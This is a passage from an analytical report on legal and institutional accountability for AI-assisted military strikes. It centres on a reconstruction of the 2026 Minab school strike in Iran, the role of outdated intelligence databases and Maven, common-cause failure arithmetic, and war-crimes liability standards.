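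UN missions work similarly, with more authority but often less access. The Human Rights Council can appoint investigators but can't make a state admit them, and Israel has refused entry to the Council's commission on the occupied Palestinian territory. These missions usually need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, a lower standard than for a criminal conviction. They also preserve evidence that prosecutors may use years later, but they can't order Palantir or Central Command to produce logs.

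### Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but outside the chain of command that approves strikes. US law gives the office access to the personnel and materials it considers necessary. It can also subpoena testimony from people outside the government, such as a Palantir engineer. An Army investigating officer could only invite the engineer to answer questions.

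The defense secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect operational plans or intelligence, but must then inform Congress. The president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. The office can only recommend changes, so the Pentagon's policy chief could simply dispute its findings on the civilian harm program. Its reports are still useful to legislators, and a letter to Hegseth from Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cites the harm program report page by page.

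On 11 May 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of targeting at Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America. According to the office's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), evaluators will determine whether staff followed the six phases of the targeting cycle. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026) reports that the evaluation covers the boat strikes and that the office started it without a request from Congress. The office gave no completion date and won't examine whether the strikes were legal, according to Newsday (2026).

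The evaluators could find that staff completed every phase and still not learn whether the people on board were smugglers. But to check phase 2 properly, they would need the files showing how staff developed and vetted each target, and those might also show what software contributed. The announcement doesn't mention AI, but it says the office may revise the objective, so evaluators could add a question about AI's role.

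### What Congress tried in 2026

Congress can subpoena witnesses, hear secret testimony and withhold money. But in the first weeks of the Iran war, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee told reporters they didn't know how the military was using AI. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, couldn't say whether a person always approved strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he said, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, wanted much more information and promised to push for classified briefings.

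In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the Minab strike. According to the news site Common Dreams, they asked whether forces had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so whether a human had verified it. These were the right questions, but the Democrats were in the minority and a letter has no legal force. Hegseth later told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as KTVZ reported, but that could be true even if Maven had put the school at the top of a target list.

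Senator Ruben Gallego wrote in June about the planned revision of Directive 3000.09 and, according to DefenseScoop (2026), asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had its own civilian harm staff. A Pentagon official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the human operator, which indicates who might take the blame but not what the operator could see.

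In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel spending until he handed over overdue reports, according to Defense News (2026). Under the bill, his office could spend no more than 25 percent of its travel funds until Congress received unredacted investigations of the Minab strike and three strikes in Yemen, with "all relevant supporting documents", according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The last phrase matters most for AI because it could cover software logs that the investigators' report leaves out.

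Congress had tried a milder limit in the 2026 defense bill, which let Hegseth spend only 75 percent of his travel budget until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of boat strikes, according to Raw Story. The new Senate bill requires such video again, so the first attempt evidently didn't get senators everything they wanted. A tighter limit may work better, but a secretary could still accept less travel and keep withholding a report.

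In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of the Minab strike and a plan to prevent another. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Associated Press had reported in June that the investigation was believed to have ended in May. Both could be right if investigators had finished a draft that senior officials hadn't approved. According to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

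The defense bills for 2027 could also help future investigators. Just Security describes a Senate section that would create a repository of incidents in which autonomous weapons or military AI failed, and another that would require a clear human chain of command for every use of force. A House section would start a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House committee's extension of Directive 3000.09 to targeting software would require auditability and traceability. Its bill would also require reporting on the Minab investigation, according to the committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027*.

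A repository of AI failures can include only failures that somebody recognizes. It would probably have missed the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq, because the military couldn't establish whether AI played any part. Just Security found that none of the individual Senate bills behind these provisions deals with investigations after a strike, and that they give little guidance on which records are needed to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision. One of the bills, from Senator Mark Kelly, would at least require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions.

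None of this is law yet. On 30 June the House rejected the rule for debating its bill by 198 votes to 224, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The vote is poor evidence of members' views on AI, because the rule would also have attached a disputed elections law. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. Provisions in the earlier versions may not survive the negotiations.

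Congress could ask better questions at no extra cost. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) proposes questions for defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, had earlier suggested questioning officials about the boat strikes one phase of the targeting cycle at a time, so that they couldn't hide behind jargon. The same approach would suit AI. For phase 2, a senator could ask who last confirmed what a building was for, and on what date, which an official couldn't answer by saying that a human made the decision.

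### The Dutch inquiry into Hawija

The inquiry into the Dutch bombing of Hawija shows how much investigators can learn when they have access to one state's secrets but an ally holds the rest. In 2015 American staff developed the target, an Islamic State bomb factory, and estimated the likely damage. The US-led coalition then assigned the strike to Dutch F-16s. A Dutch officer at the coalition's air operations center in Qatar, known as the red card holder and advised by a military lawyer, could refuse any mission on the Netherlands' behalf.

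This veto gave the Netherlands control over its own aircraft but no way to verify what it was told. The red card holder could check whether a bomb factory was a permitted target and whether the estimate of civilian harm was within Dutch limits. But the officer depended largely on the Americans to find out whether families lived nearby, and the Americans decided how much of their intelligence to share. A small air force that refused every target it couldn't verify independently would fly few missions.

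Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, led the commission that the government later appointed to investigate the strike. The commission had access to classified Dutch files, but it couldn't force anyone to testify and had no authority over American agencies. It concluded in its January 2025 report that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American intelligence and that the defense ministry had given parliament incorrect and incomplete information.

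The commission couldn't establish exactly how many people had died. The Dutch peace organization PAX and Utrecht University had interviewed survivors and counted at least 85 civilian deaths, but they had no access to the files on how Dutch officers approved the mission. The commission also lacked cockpit video of the strike, which the ministry had said no longer existed. The ministry found the video a few weeks after the commission's report came out.

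No public evidence suggests that AI helped select the factory. If a similar target came from Maven today, a Dutch officer might receive the same kind of description without learning that a language model had written it. A later Dutch commission would need American consent to see the model's output or test results. Even a British public inquiry, which can compel witnesses and hear secret evidence in private, has no power over an American agency. The best time for a government to ask for access is before a campaign, while the United States still wants its aircraft.

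### Hanan v. Germany and the US courts

In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz. An informant had said that only insurgents were there. The bombs killed many civilians who had come to collect fuel, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because they found that the colonel had believed the informant and had not intended to kill civilians.

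Hanan argued that Germany hadn't investigated properly. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty under the human rights convention to investigate these deaths even though they happened in Afghanistan, partly because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers there. The court unanimously found the German investigation adequate. It didn't decide whether the bombing itself was lawful.

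The ruling could help families of people killed in AI-assisted strikes by European forces, because it lets them challenge an inadequate investigation. But if a colonel honestly believed a model's label, prosecutors might rule out intent and close the case without examining the model. The court hasn't decided whether an adequate investigation requires examining the model. Investigators should probably do so when the label was the main reason for the strike, because otherwise they can't judge whether the colonel's belief had any basis.

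National courts can go further. In 2022 a district court in The Hague ruled that the 2007 Dutch bombing of a walled farmhouse in Chora, Afghanistan, was unlawful because the state hadn't adequately explained why it considered the farmhouse a military target. The judges didn't need to find the mistake in the intelligence to reach that ruling. A state that couldn't produce a log of an AI-assisted strike might lose a similar case for lack of evidence.

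US courts usually refuse to rule on whether a military strike was lawful. Under the political question doctrine, judges leave some decisions to the president and Congress. A federal appeals court used the doctrine in 2010 to dismiss a suit over the 1998 missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory, and again in 2017 to dismiss a suit over two Yemenis killed by a drone. The court reasoned that judges have no good standard for reviewing the choice of a military target and that the Constitution gives decisions about war to the elected branches. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the 2017 result but wrote that congressional oversight "is a joke". The government also has broad immunity from damages claims over combat and over harm abroad.

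The state secrets privilege can end a case even when a judge is willing to hear it. In 2017 two journalists sued because they believed they were on an American kill list. A leaked document had shown that an algorithm searching phone and travel data for suspicious patterns had flagged one of them, Ahmad Zaidan. The judge dismissed Zaidan's claims but allowed those of the other journalist, an American named Bilal Abdul Kareem, to proceed. A year later she dismissed Kareem's claims too, because the government said that confirming or denying that he was a target would reveal secrets. An appeals court then ruled that he hadn't plausibly shown that the United States had attacked him.

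Litigation can still reveal information by accident. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief stated under oath in June 2026, for a lawsuit against xAI, that Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind more than 2,000 munitions fired at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Reports that Grok "generated" 2,000 targets probably come from this statement, but they go further than it does. "Contributed to workflows" could mean choosing a building to strike or editing a paragraph.

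### Secrecy and disclosure

Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of a strike record secret. A log may reveal where a drone was flying or who was informing on a militant group. If an enemy learned that a model recognizes launchers by their wheels, its crews could cover the wheels and put both soldiers and civilians at greater risk. Allies may stop sharing intelligence, and witnesses may be less candid, if they expect the information to be published. Early publication can also damage a criminal case.

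These reasons apply to some facts much more than others. The Pentagon could disclose, without identifying a drone or an informant, how old the fuel depot's database entry was, that the warning about it was deleted and how long the analyst spent on the folder. The US military released more than 3,000 redacted pages within seven months of the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, while American forces were still fighting in Afghanistan. A presidential order also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment.

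If Bloomberg's account of the Minab report is correct, secrecy is a poor explanation for the delay, because an informant would be in as much danger after an election as before it. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who thinks the administration didn't want to remind voters of the strike.

Showing the full file only to investigators with security clearances would protect most secrets, and it works well when they can publish their conclusions. It works less well in closed briefings, because a senator who learns there that a model mislabeled a school generally can't tell the public or ask Airwars whether the same thing happened elsewhere.

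## The Minab school strike and how several checks fail together

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The missiles were almost certainly American, and the school was apparently targeted because a US database still listed the building as part of a naval base.

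Satellite images, video and the victims' names establish most of what happened on the ground. Much less is certain about what went wrong inside the US military. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly all the details come from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

### The morning of the strike

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the school's staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. and phoned parents to collect their children. Hundreds of pupils were probably in the building. One father took his ten-year-old son away and heard the explosions about ten minutes later.

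Accounts differ on when the missiles hit and how many there were. An injured teacher quoted by Airwars put the first at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45 and reports three missiles. The later time seems more likely because one mother remembered a teacher calling her at 11. According to several accounts, the principal moved pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and the next missile hit that room.

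The interval between the missiles matters because someone might have had a chance to call off the later ones. If they arrived less than a minute apart, nobody could have reassessed the target in between. With a longer interval, someone with live imagery of the school might have been able to, but the crew that fired the missiles couldn't see it.

ProPublica reports that Bellingcat, a group that investigates open-source evidence, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

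Iranian state media soon gave a death toll of 168, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from the clinic next door and a teacher's unborn child. Airwars has since identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the maximum death toll at 168. Shajareh Tayyebeh had separate floors for boys and girls, though many early reports called it a girls' school. In the prosecutor's count, 73 of the 120 pupils were boys.

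### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which reports to Iran's supreme leader. In satellite images from 2013, the building and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and notes a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. According to Just Security, the building had also lost its watchtowers and gained a sports field and blue and pink walls. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

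In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the school was "located on an active IRGC cruise missile base", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Associated Press also places the school within the base's outer walls, though fenced off from the rest of the site. Cooper may be right about the location, but a school inside a base is still a civilian object unless the enemy uses it for military purposes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) noted in March that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in the school grounds.

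The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had traced the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency. The agency's data still labeled the building as military, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the strike coordinates.

At least one American analyst had noticed the change, according to an account published in July by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times and summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019 the analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. The building went through several more reviews, but nobody corrected its entry. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and added that the people who developed targets didn't know the building was a school.

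The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. An analyst could therefore find an error, record it properly and still leave the target entry unchanged.

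Old imagery may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, roughly two years after the play area became visible. If so, anyone who studied it closely might have recognized a school. Staff may instead have trusted the label, or checked only whether the building was still standing.

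The no-strike list didn't stop the strike either. Wes Bryant, formerly of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that Pentagon staff knew the list was out of date. The Center had been updating it until Hegseth cut the Center's staff. Nobody has shown that the updates would have covered Minab before the strike, but listing Iranian schools would have been an obvious first step.

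### The last days before the strike

The compound was probably a deliberate target from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, according to former military officials cited in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). They said people normally review such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a closer comparison of satellite images. Officers are also supposed to check old DIA data against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

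Senior commanders reportedly had warnings that such a check was needed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report from 7 July in which three sources described repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years old and needed vetting again. Commanders went ahead anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", because commanders didn't want to delay target lists at the start of the war.

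These alerts apparently concerned the age of the intelligence on many targets. None of CNN's sources described an alert that this building was a school. Warnings that appear on a large share of targets are easy to dismiss because most of those targets will be correctly identified.

Acting on the alerts might not have taken long. If 500 of the first 1,000 targets had carried an alert, and an analyst had needed half an hour to compare each of those with a new image, ten analysts working 12-hour shifts could have finished in about two days. Commanders may have had good military reasons not to postpone the attack, including surprise, but they could have struck recently vetted targets first. The buildings on the naval base would still have been there two days later, though its weapons and crews might have been moved.

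The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a longer Bloomberg investigation from September, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. US forces received an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. No civilian harm official reviewed the site, and Central Command had only one left after the staffing cuts.

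The two reports are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources described a platform that warned about old data, while Bloomberg's described one that failed to. The sources may have been talking about different programs. Or the general alerts may have appeared while Maven failed to flag that newer evidence contradicted its entry for this building. The difference matters for preventing another such strike. If commanders bypassed a working alert, a better alert might not help much. If staff relied on the software for a check it didn't perform, somebody should have told them what it could do.

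### What is not known about legal review and approval

Each check gave somebody a possible chance to catch the error, but the public record leaves large gaps.

| Check | What could have revealed the school | What is still not public |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | The 2019 note, newer imagery, the school's website | Why several reviews left the entry unchanged |
| Optional vetting | A fresh look at the evidence behind the entry | Whether Central Command asked for it |
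| Collateral damage estimate | A search for civilian buildings around the aim point | The estimate, and whether it counted anyone in the school |
| Approving commander | The age of the intelligence | Who approved this target, at what level, and after how long |
| Legal adviser | The date of the last evidence | Whether a lawyer reviewed this target individually or saw the alerts |
| Civilian harm staff | Maps and lists of schools from outside the targeting system | Whether anyone considered consulting them |
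| Missile crew | Very little, since the crew couldn't see the building | Whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles |

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has confirmed whether it used target vetting, the separate check on the intelligence behind a target. Current doctrine makes this check optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder. The vetting might have taken place and failed, or a commander might have skipped it.

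The legal review is equally unclear. Albergotti's sources said that military lawyers examine Central Command's target list, but a lawyer could have approved the Minab entry years ago, in the final week, or as one line in a long list. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the DIA's label wouldn't have found the error, which is probably true if the lawyer saw only the label. But a lawyer who also saw an alert that the intelligence was years old could have asked for a new picture, so it matters whether lawyers saw the alerts that CNN described.

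The false label could also have lowered the collateral damage estimate and kept the decision with a more junior officer, as in the earlier warehouse example. Nobody has published the estimate or the rules on who could approve the strike, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### The delayed inquiry

Military analysts assess a strike in up to three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the United States was responsible. Three sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July.

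A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying the Pentagon had meant its internal investigation to replace the third stage because the case needed an independent inquiry by people outside Central Command and the agencies involved. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA would have been examining an error in its own data. Another of CNN's sources replied that the two reviews could have happened at the same time.

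The sources also suggested a less flattering reason. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said senior leaders didn't want that to happen again.

A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted an initial version in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command then kept it, and an official told CNN that the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years. CNN's sources said the command had also "locked down" information from interviews with people involved in the strike, so that only a handful of officers could see it.

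This secrecy could have affected later strikes. When the first two stages ended, US forces probably still had more than half of their roughly 13,000 targets left to strike, even after the intense opening days. Commanders needed to know quickly which other database entries had the same weakness, whoever was to blame for this one. They may have received a general warning about old data, but there is no public evidence that anyone rechecked the remaining targets.

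Trump's statements have changed several times. On 7 March he said the strike was "done by Iran". He later said he didn't know enough about it and would accept the inquiry's result, according to Reuters (2026). In June he said "mistakes are made", as Common Dreams reported, but around the end of that month he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

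The investigation was nearly complete by October, when Bloomberg reported the plan to withhold the report until after the elections. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the main conclusions, which were that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the elections, so the public has only officials' descriptions of these conclusions.

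### The UN mission's finding

The most detailed public official findings come from outside the United States. On 17 September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the finding covers the Minab strike and another the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. Together the two strikes killed at least 178 civilians.

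Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school building. The mission rejected the possibility that a missile aimed at the neighboring base had gone astray, but planners could still have chosen the building on purpose while wrongly believing it was a naval facility, as the reports of a database error describe.

According to Crust News, the mission found that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Whether that failure is a crime depends on the mental state the law requires.

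The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The mission had no access to American target files, so it couldn't establish what each officer knew. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the same report accused Iran's authorities of crimes against humanity. That makes it hard to dismiss the mission as friendly to Tehran. The Pentagon could answer the mission most convincingly by publishing its own evidence.

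### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

A wrong database entry can defeat several checks at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose that four checks each miss 30 percent of wrong targets, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that a wrong target gets past all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 percent. If a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 wrong ones, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.16, or about one for every six such lists.

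Now suppose that 10 percent of the errors are invisible to all four checks, because each check depends on the same false entry. Those errors always get through. The other 90 percent still face four independent checks. If b is the invisible share and m₁ to m₄ are the miss rates for visible errors, the share of errors that pass is:

P = b + (1 − b) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄

With these numbers, P = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0081, or about 10.7 percent. The same 20 wrong targets would now result in an expected 2.1 wrong strikes, 13 times as many as before. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has published the true miss rates, the invisible share or the number of wrong targets on the first day's list.

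The table shows what happens when a force changes one part of this example.

| Situation | Share of errors that pass | Wrong strikes expected from 20 wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent checks, no invisible errors | 0.8% | 0.16 |
| 10% of errors invisible to all four | 10.7% | 2.1 |
| The same, plus a fifth check that uses the same data | 10.2% | 2.0 |
| Four hurried checks that each miss 50% of visible errors | 15.6% | 3.1 |
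| Better data, so that only 5% of errors are invisible | 5.8% | 1.2 |
| One of the four checks uses separate data and catches 70% of the otherwise invisible errors | 3.7% | 0.7 |

Adding a fifth officer who reads the same folder hardly helps, because even four perfect readers couldn't get the share below 10 percent. Giving one of the existing four a separate source of information helps much more and requires no extra approval step. At Minab, that person might have been a civilian harm specialist with a map of the city's schools, or an analyst who could see the 2019 note.

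A force that tested its checks one at a time could easily miss their shared weakness. In the example, each check misses all of the invisible errors and 30 percent of the rest, so testing it alone would show a miss rate of 37 percent. An evaluator who multiplied the four miss rates together would predict that 1.9 percent of errors pass all four checks, but 10.7 percent actually do. To find the shared weakness, the evaluator would have to send the same false entries through all four checks and count how many pass.

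Real errors don't divide as neatly as they do in the formula. Someone who read only the database entry would not have known about the school, but a recent satellite image would have shown it, and senior commanders could reportedly see how old the data was. The Minab strike therefore probably combined two failures, a false entry that misled several people and haste that led others to skip the check that could have exposed it. Haste can make a shared error worse because people under pressure tend to drop the slow checks that use separate evidence and keep the quick ones that use the folder.

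### Was AI the cause?

In the days after the strike, many people suspected Claude, one of Maven's language models. Albergotti reported on 18 March that this was wrong. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who had built the target list over many years. They said AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, while the naval base had been on file for a long time. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models were responsible, and Just Security wrote that officials considered this unlikely.

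In April, Crootof argued that the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process" was to blame for the strike, whether or not AI was involved. She thought bad data had probably led to it, and that AI could turn bad data into bad results faster and on a larger scale. She believed that blaming the technology would distract from people's decisions about how to use it.

There is good evidence for her position. The school had separated from the base by 2016, so the false label was older than Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017. The disconnected databases and bypassed alerts would have been dangerous without AI too. The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Iran's navy was a priority in 2026, so planners working by hand might well have put the Minab base on the first day's target list.

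The claim that AI chose the school has little support. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times wrote that Claude doesn't directly create targets. None of these accounts shows that Claude proposed the school as a target or that anyone relied on its advice about the building.

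Still, AI could have contributed in other ways. Leaders might have demanded a longer list because software could process targets in minutes. Staff who expected Maven to catch stale data might have checked less themselves. Just Security suggests that a tool like Maven could also have "laundered" the old label by making it seem better supported by analysis than it was. Bloomberg's account of the unreleased report most directly supports the possibility that staff checked less, since it says investigators found overreliance on AI. That finding is weaker than the claim in Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", which leaves out the old intelligence and staffing cuts that his article describes.

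Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After Minab, it added features to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A company can improve a product after an accident it didn't cause, so the update is not an admission, though Erfan treats it as close to one. But it suggests that such a check was technically possible, which makes it more important to know whether the Pentagon had ever asked for one and what Palantir had told users to expect.

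Overreliance on AI and a bad process are compatible explanations, because leaders decide how much staff must rely on software and how much time they have to check it. Crootof is therefore right about where most of the responsibility lies, but her argument is less persuasive if it suggests that AI's role hardly matters. Even if the Pentagon repaired the database and hired more analysts, officers might still assume that Maven had checked things they hadn't checked themselves.

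Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said the command had a duty to verify that its intelligence was accurate. The Decoder reports his view that there is no excuse for failing to do so, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. Albergotti argues instead that software might have found the school by comparing new satellite images with old ones, or simply by searching the internet.

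Maven's logs could help settle how much AI contributed. They might show whether the system proposed the building or displayed an entry that people had already approved, and whether anyone opened a recent image. Investigators would have to interview staff to find out what they thought Maven had checked. They could also run the first day's list again without Maven's rankings to see whether the school would still have been on it. If so, the software probably didn't select the school, but people may still have skipped checking the building because they relied on the software.

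## Who can be held responsible in law

Four kinds of legal responsibility can apply after a mistaken strike, and each requires different proof. So a court may find that a state broke the law even though no individual committed a crime, and an officer may be removed from command over a lawful strike.

| Kind | Whom it can reach | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Any individual: operator, approving commander, senior commander, legal adviser or developer | That this person committed or contributed to a crime, with the state of mind the law requires |
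| Disciplinary | People in uniform, including commanders and legal advisers, but not a company's engineers | A breach of duty or poor performance; carelessness can be enough |
| State | The state whose forces carried out the strike | That the strike broke one of the state's international obligations |
| Civil | Usually the government or a company | Harm, a link to the defendant and usually fault, in a court willing to hear the case |

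Discipline is the easiest of these to impose. A general can reprimand an analyst or remove a colonel from command without proving a crime. Its main weakness is that the superiors who decide whether to act may share the blame.

Military law also has offenses that are less serious than war crimes. American officers can face a court-martial for dereliction if they neglect a duty, or for involuntary manslaughter if their culpable negligence unlawfully kills someone. In 2012 Frank Wuterich, a Marine sergeant whose squad had killed 24 Iraqis in Haditha, pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction and served no time in prison.

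Legal advisers and developers can be guilty as accomplices, but a prosecutor must prove more than that their work contributed to a bad strike. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose company supplied the poison gas Zyklon B, because he knew that the SS was using it to kill people. An engineer who sells a detection model with a known error rate is in a very different position, because he may know only that the model will sometimes be wrong.

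### Why most mistaken strikes are not war crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the most widely used definitions of war crimes. Prosecutors must prove that a person accused of attacking civilians intentionally directed the attack at them, or that a person accused of causing excessive civilian harm knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Article 30 sets intent and knowledge as the general standard. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the ICC, but the court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine has joined.

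Suppose a colonel knows that a targeting system is wrong about one person in ten, the rate that officers reported for Lavender. The colonel approves each target within seconds, and a strike kills a shopkeeper the system had listed as a fighter.

The colonel meant to kill this man but mistook him for a fighter, which lawyers call a mistake of fact. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a law professor who also advises the ICC's prosecutor, gives the example of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank. In his view, no court could convict that soldier of a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask instead whether relying on the AI system was a reasonable mistake.

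Heller's reading fits the Rome Statute better. If a crime requires intent or knowledge, an honest mistake defeats the charge even if it was foolish, although judges may doubt that anyone honestly held a very foolish belief. Whether the mistake was reasonable matters for charges of manslaughter and dereliction, and for whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict. The colonel may therefore have violated the duty to verify targets without committing a war crime.

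The colonel is more likely to be convicted if recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is enough for guilt. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which the Red Cross commentary on the protocol interprets as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites an ICC decision for the stricter rule that such crimes require direct intent. The same dispute affects the UN mission's finding on Minab, because a failure worse than negligence might be reckless without being intentional.

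A prosecutor could try to prove knowledge from the number of strikes. If the colonel approves 100 targets, and each has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997 percent. The colonel is then practically certain to attack somebody who isn't a fighter, but doesn't know which target that will be.

This argument is too broad. Even at an error rate of 1 percent, a commander who approves 1,000 targets is about as certain as the colonel to make a mistake, so almost every large air campaign would be criminal. A better test is what the colonel could have done about the errors. If a five-minute check would have caught half of them, and no urgent threat prevented it, skipping the check looks reckless. If no better check was available, the colonel would have a stronger defense, though a one in ten chance of killing the wrong person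 may itself be a reason not to strike.

### Command responsibility from Yamashita to Bemba

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander failed to prevent or punish. It is attractive in AI cases because prosecutors don't have to prove that the commander intended the crime.

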